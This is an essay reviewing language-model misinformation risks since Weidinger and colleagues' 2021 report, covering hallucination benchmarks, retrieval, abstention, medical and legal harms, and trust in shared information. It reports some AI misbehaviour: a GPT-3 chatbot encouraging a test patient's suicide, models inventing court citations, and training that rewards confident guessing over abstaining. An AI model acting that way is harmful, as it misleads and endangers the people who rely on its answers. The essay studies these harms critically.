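Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, and Claude Fable 5.1's works out at about 69%, although only about a quarter of its attempted answers are wrong. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score is at most 46, which implies that it answers at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

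The benchmark consists of difficult questions that test recall, so these figures do not show how often the models make mistakes in everyday use.

### What has become of the prediction about scale

Weidinger and colleagues' main claim, that scale would not fully solve the problem, has held. Models have grown much larger since 2021, but the most accurate one on this benchmark still answers more than a fifth of the questions incorrectly.

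The finding that larger models did worse has not proved true as a general rule. Artificial Analysis suggested that size may have helped xAI's Grok 4 take first place for accuracy in 2025. Kalai and colleagues note that training after the initial stage has also reduced the kind of error that TruthfulQA tests for, such as repeating conspiracy theories. Some errors disappear with a better model. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of model that uses only the previous two words, so it cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", while a model that uses the whole sentence can. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, counted correctly.

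These improvements had several causes, so they don't show what size alone would have achieved. Small models can also avoid false statements. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, in Artificial Analysis' results for the original version of the benchmark. A model that small cannot have learned many of the answers, so it presumably abstained on nearly everything.

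### Retrieval and cited sources

The 2022 version of the taxonomy named two remedies for false statements: letting a model retrieve documents before it answers, and having it cite its sources. Retrieval directly addresses errors about facts that change over time or appear only once in the training data. It also supplies some of the context that the 2021 report found missing.

Huang (2026) reviews 116 works in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* and explains why systems still make errors when they use retrieval. The system has to look for the right evidence, decide which source to trust and use the relevant passage. A mistake at any of these steps can lead to the same wrong answer. If a question requires two facts and the system gets the first one wrong, its later searches may produce a coherent answer about the wrong person. A model may also overlook a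 passage because of where it appears in a long prompt.

An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. If a user asks who holds an office and the retrieved page names the previous holder, a model that copies the name will be wrong. In such cases, methods that make a model rely more heavily on retrieved text make the answer worse. Citations let a reader check where a claim came from, but several pages may all have copied the same mistaken article.

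One experiment that Huang describes tested whether keeping track of sources helps a model answer accurately. The researchers labelled each passage as either retrieved or generated by the model. Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions, fell by 0.7 on another and rose by 0.6 overall. The effect was small, and citations may mainly benefit readers who check them.

Retrieval also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a search finds nothing useful, a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess.

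### Teaching models to abstain

Training a model to reason better can make it worse at abstaining. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites a benchmark of 20 datasets on which reasoning training degraded abstention by 24% on average, though that figure comes from only two pairs of models. Ravikumar attributes this to training that rewards a correct final answer and gives nothing for declining, so the model learns always to answer.

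Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested a more direct approach on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They used a rescaled version of Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, with thresholds of 65% and 85%. Stating the threshold in the prompt helped little. The model still answered 79.4% of the questions in TriviaQA, and 42.9% of its answers were wrong.

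They then left the model's answers unchanged and tried two filters for deciding which ones to show. For the simpler filter, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and adjusted the resulting probability using separate questions. For the other, they trained a copy of the model on 8,000 earlier answers marked right or wrong. The trained filter showed more answers than the simpler one (30.9% against 20.2%), and fewer of them were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%). Training the model itself to abstain, by rewarding it according to the scoring rule, gave no consistent improvement.

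The trained filter did much worse on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, where 43.0% of the answers it showed were marked wrong. Under the scoring rule, it would have scored better by showing none. The automatic grading was part of the problem because it accepted only exact matches with listed answers. Terven and colleagues checked 62 answers from the two datasets that the grader had marked wrong, and judged 40 of them to be right. That sample was not representative, and correcting those grades still did not show that the filter was better than showing no answers.

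The filters are still relevant to Weidinger and colleagues' doubt about whether training on text could capture what makes a statement true. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B's assessment of its own answers ranked a right answer above a wrong one 78% of the time, and the trained filter did so 85% of the time. On NQ-Open, the figures were 65% and 79%.

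## Harm to people who act on answers, and to trust in shared information

Error rates measure harm only indirectly, because harm also depends on whether people believe a false answer and who uses a true one. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues proposed evaluating AI systems in three layers: capability (what a system can output), human interaction (how people use it and respond to it), and systemic impact (how it affects society, the economy and the environment).

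"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" (2023) uses misinformation to illustrate evaluation in three layers: a model's capabilities, people's interactions with it, and its effects on society. Results in one layer don't determine results in the next. For example, a realistic video of a cat scuba diving is false, but it would mislead hardly anyone. Researchers can work on all three layers at once, although they can measure effects on society only after a system is widely used.

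### True answers that do harm

True answers can also harm people who act on them. The 2021 report classed an accurate reply to a suicidal user as an information hazard. Under misinformation harms, Weidinger and colleagues described a real test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot built on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and the chatbot said yes. A test of factual accuracy would mark the first reply correct and couldn't assess the second, which is encouragement rather than a factual claim. Both replies are dangerous because of who is asking and what help that person has.

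A grave diagnosis raises a similar problem. In neonatal intensive care, staff commonly hold back some of the bad news from vulnerable relatives, such as frail grandparents, until someone is there to support them. A chatbot that explains a test result may be as accurate as a doctor, but it usually can't tell whether the patient is alone.

When a model reveals software flaws or secrets, the harm mostly falls on people outside the conversation. For example, a long online thread about an unsolved coding problem may point to a weakness that still exists. A model could pass this information to someone who lacked access to the documents or the tools to search them.

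Suppressing such answers has drawbacks too, since the people who maintain a program need to know about its flaws. The report says that researchers can decide case by case whether to publish a dataset or a paper, but that what a model reveals probably can't be controlled in the same way. In its discussion of toxic language, it says a model that avoids hate speech by returning nothing about the Holocaust, while still answering questions about the Cultural Revolution, would help to erase knowledge of the Holocaust.

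### Removing dangerous material from training

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, so Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that, on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

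The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but they removed only 9.5 points, or about a sixth, of what would have been a 57-point improvement over K3. The most likely explanation is that breaking into a program takes much the same skills as writing and repairing one. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, and no developer would want to remove the data that taught it to program. In the 2022 taxonomy's terms, this is closer to inference than to a leak, and deleting documents works best against leaks.

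However, it did not test removing the material from the beginning. Kimi, Moonshot's product site, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with extensive further training, so the cuts probably did not remove what K3 had already learned. Deletion might also work better for dangerous knowledge that depends on a few specialised documents and that a model cannot easily infer from ordinary text.

### Good diagnoses and poor decisions

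In the 2021 report's invented exchange about a sudden headache, the error is in the model's diagnosis. Models have since become much better at diagnosis, at least when they handle the whole case. Microsoft's MAI-DxO works like a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and debate before settling on an answer. Park (2026), writing for the South Korean news site iNews24, reported its results on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system diagnosed 83% of them correctly, compared with 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and the web and 22% for those who could not. On emergency cases, it scored 80% and doctors 47%.

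The doctors were generalists and internists, but cases as hard as the journal's would normally go to specialists or teams. The cases were also simulated, and the system received the evidence it asked for. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that performance in simulations does not establish what would happen to patients, which Microsoft plans to study at a Boston hospital.

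Members of the public have to decide what to tell a chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to imagine being the patient. Each participant named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

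When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models' answers included at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. This fell to between 66% and 73% in conversations with participants, who named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their own final answers.

In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant's first message gave the model only part of the information it needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in just seven of those. Participants also left out some of the model's correct suggestions. They were only partly to blame, because just 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and participants had to pick out the right ones without medical training.

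The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose what to do. About 43% of all choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. One pair of conversations closely resembles the invented exchange of 2021. Two users sent similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

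The participants were acting out a scenario, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms more fully or press harder for an answer. The three models are also old now, and a newer one might ask for the missing symptoms, as Microsoft's system asks for evidence. But better scores on medical tests wouldn't show that the problem was solved. In Bean and colleagues' study, the models' scores on exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. Simulated patients played by a language model did better than the real participants and only weakly predicted their results.

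### Invented cases in court

Courts provide some of the clearest records of people acting on false answers. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in cases where a party relied on such material. According to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill (2026), it listed 2,184 decisions by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. An earlier version of the database listed 1,455. A separate British count, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 later that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

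These counts don't give an error rate. Charlotin records only court decisions, so the true number of filings with invented citations must be larger. The total can also rise even as models become more accurate, because more people use them. In one survey that Hicks cites, 96% of the students and graduates working at law firms over the summer said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

Invented citations are also unusually easy to catch, because a judge or an opponent can look up whether a case exists. Hicks warns of arguments that subtly hurt the client, which such a search would not reveal. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, who have no lawyer to check the work. Many of them use AI because they cannot get a lawyer, so it is unclear whether they would have done better without it.

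### Whether a more accurate model can do more harm

The 2021 report made a surprising claim about reliance. A model that is right 99% of the time, it said, may arguably be more hazardous than one that is right 50% of the time, because people would rely on it more heavily. A simple calculation shows what this would take. Let e be the share of a model's answers that are wrong, r the number of answers that people act on without checking, and c the average cost of acting on a wrong one. The expected harm is then

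H = e × r × c

The less accurate model has an error rate of 50%, and the more accurate one has an error rate of 1%. If a mistake does the same harm whichever model makes it, the more accurate model does more harm in total only if people act on more than 50 times as many of its answers without checking them.

That condition is hard to meet if people ask both models the same number of questions. If they accepted 90% of the accurate model's answers without checking, they would have to accept fewer than 1.8% of the other's. But people would surely ask the better model more questions. If they asked it ten times as many, the claim would hold as long as they accepted fewer than 18% of the other model's answers. They would probably also bring it more serious problems. If its mistakes did ten times as much harm on average, it would do more harm overall if people accepted just over five times as many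 of its answers without checking.

So the claim could be true of total harm, but it is a poor reason to prefer the less accurate model. People who act on the accurate model's answers get 99 right answers for every wrong one, compared with one right answer for every wrong one from the other model. The 2021 report does not cover benefits, and that omission matters a great deal here.

The argument is more plausible for models that are closer in accuracy, which are the ones developers usually compare. Constantin reported that on Moonshot's own test, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% for Kimi K3 to 8.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If each false claim that people relied on did the same harm, they would cancel that improvement by relying on almost three times as many unchecked claims.

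The formula also treats checking as unrelated to whether an answer is wrong. In practice, people may catch absurd mistakes and miss plausible ones, so if a better model's remaining errors are mostly plausible, its e understates the danger. The argument most needs a measurement of how reliance changes as accuracy rises. The court records can't provide one because they include only people who relied on a false answer. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study often failed to use correct suggestions, so people don't necessarily rely heavily on a model even when it has the right answer.

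### Unreliable answers and lost trust

The 99% argument is about people trusting a model too much. Weidinger and colleagues also feared that misinformation would make people trust one another and their institutions too little, leaving society without enough shared facts to make democratic decisions. Both could happen at once, for instance if people believed a chatbot over a newspaper that had checked its story. But a fall in trust is not always harmful, because people should trust a source less after finding that it is unreliable. A survey that measures only how much people trust the news cannot distinguish this justified distrust from cynicism.

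There is plenty of evidence that language models give false answers, but it doesn't show that people trust shared information less as a result. The research on trust that Weidinger and colleagues cited in 2023 was mostly about other technologies. One review found strong evidence, some of it causal, linking digital media use to low trust in politics and the media. Other work suggested that synthetic audio and video may leave people unsure what to believe, and therefore more distrustful of established sources. None of this research isolates the effect of language models' false answers.

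Their most vivid example of harm beyond the individual user is an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which spread on Twitter in May 2023. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. The episode shows that a fabrication can quickly affect a whole society. However, the damage came from people believing the image, and we can't tell from the episode whether they trusted the news less afterwards.

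A better test would compare places that gained access to a model with similar places that did not. Researchers had already compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, across places with different levels of access to ChatGPT. If trust in the news fell further where people had access to a model, that would be evidence that access had an effect. It wouldn't show that the model's errors caused the fall, because a chatbot might also draw readers away from newspapers by giving good answers. To test that, researchers would need to vary the accuracy of the answers or find places where it differed for some unrelated reason.

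In one experiment that Weidinger and colleagues cited, AI-generated texts shifted people's attitudes on policy more than human-written texts did. This is evidence of persuasion, which can spread accurate beliefs as well as false ones. Other research found that labelling some content as fake can make people more inclined to believe unlabelled content. A warning about one falsehood could therefore help another to spread, though the 2023 authors wanted researchers to test this specifically with generative AI.

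Some damage to shared information might not reduce trust. The 2021 report predicted that models would favour the account of a historical event that is most prominent in their training text, and present majority opinions as facts. Accounts that were passed on orally, written in less widely spoken languages or censored would appear less often, even if they were correct. Readers who all received the same incomplete history might agree with one another more, and trust the model that provided it.
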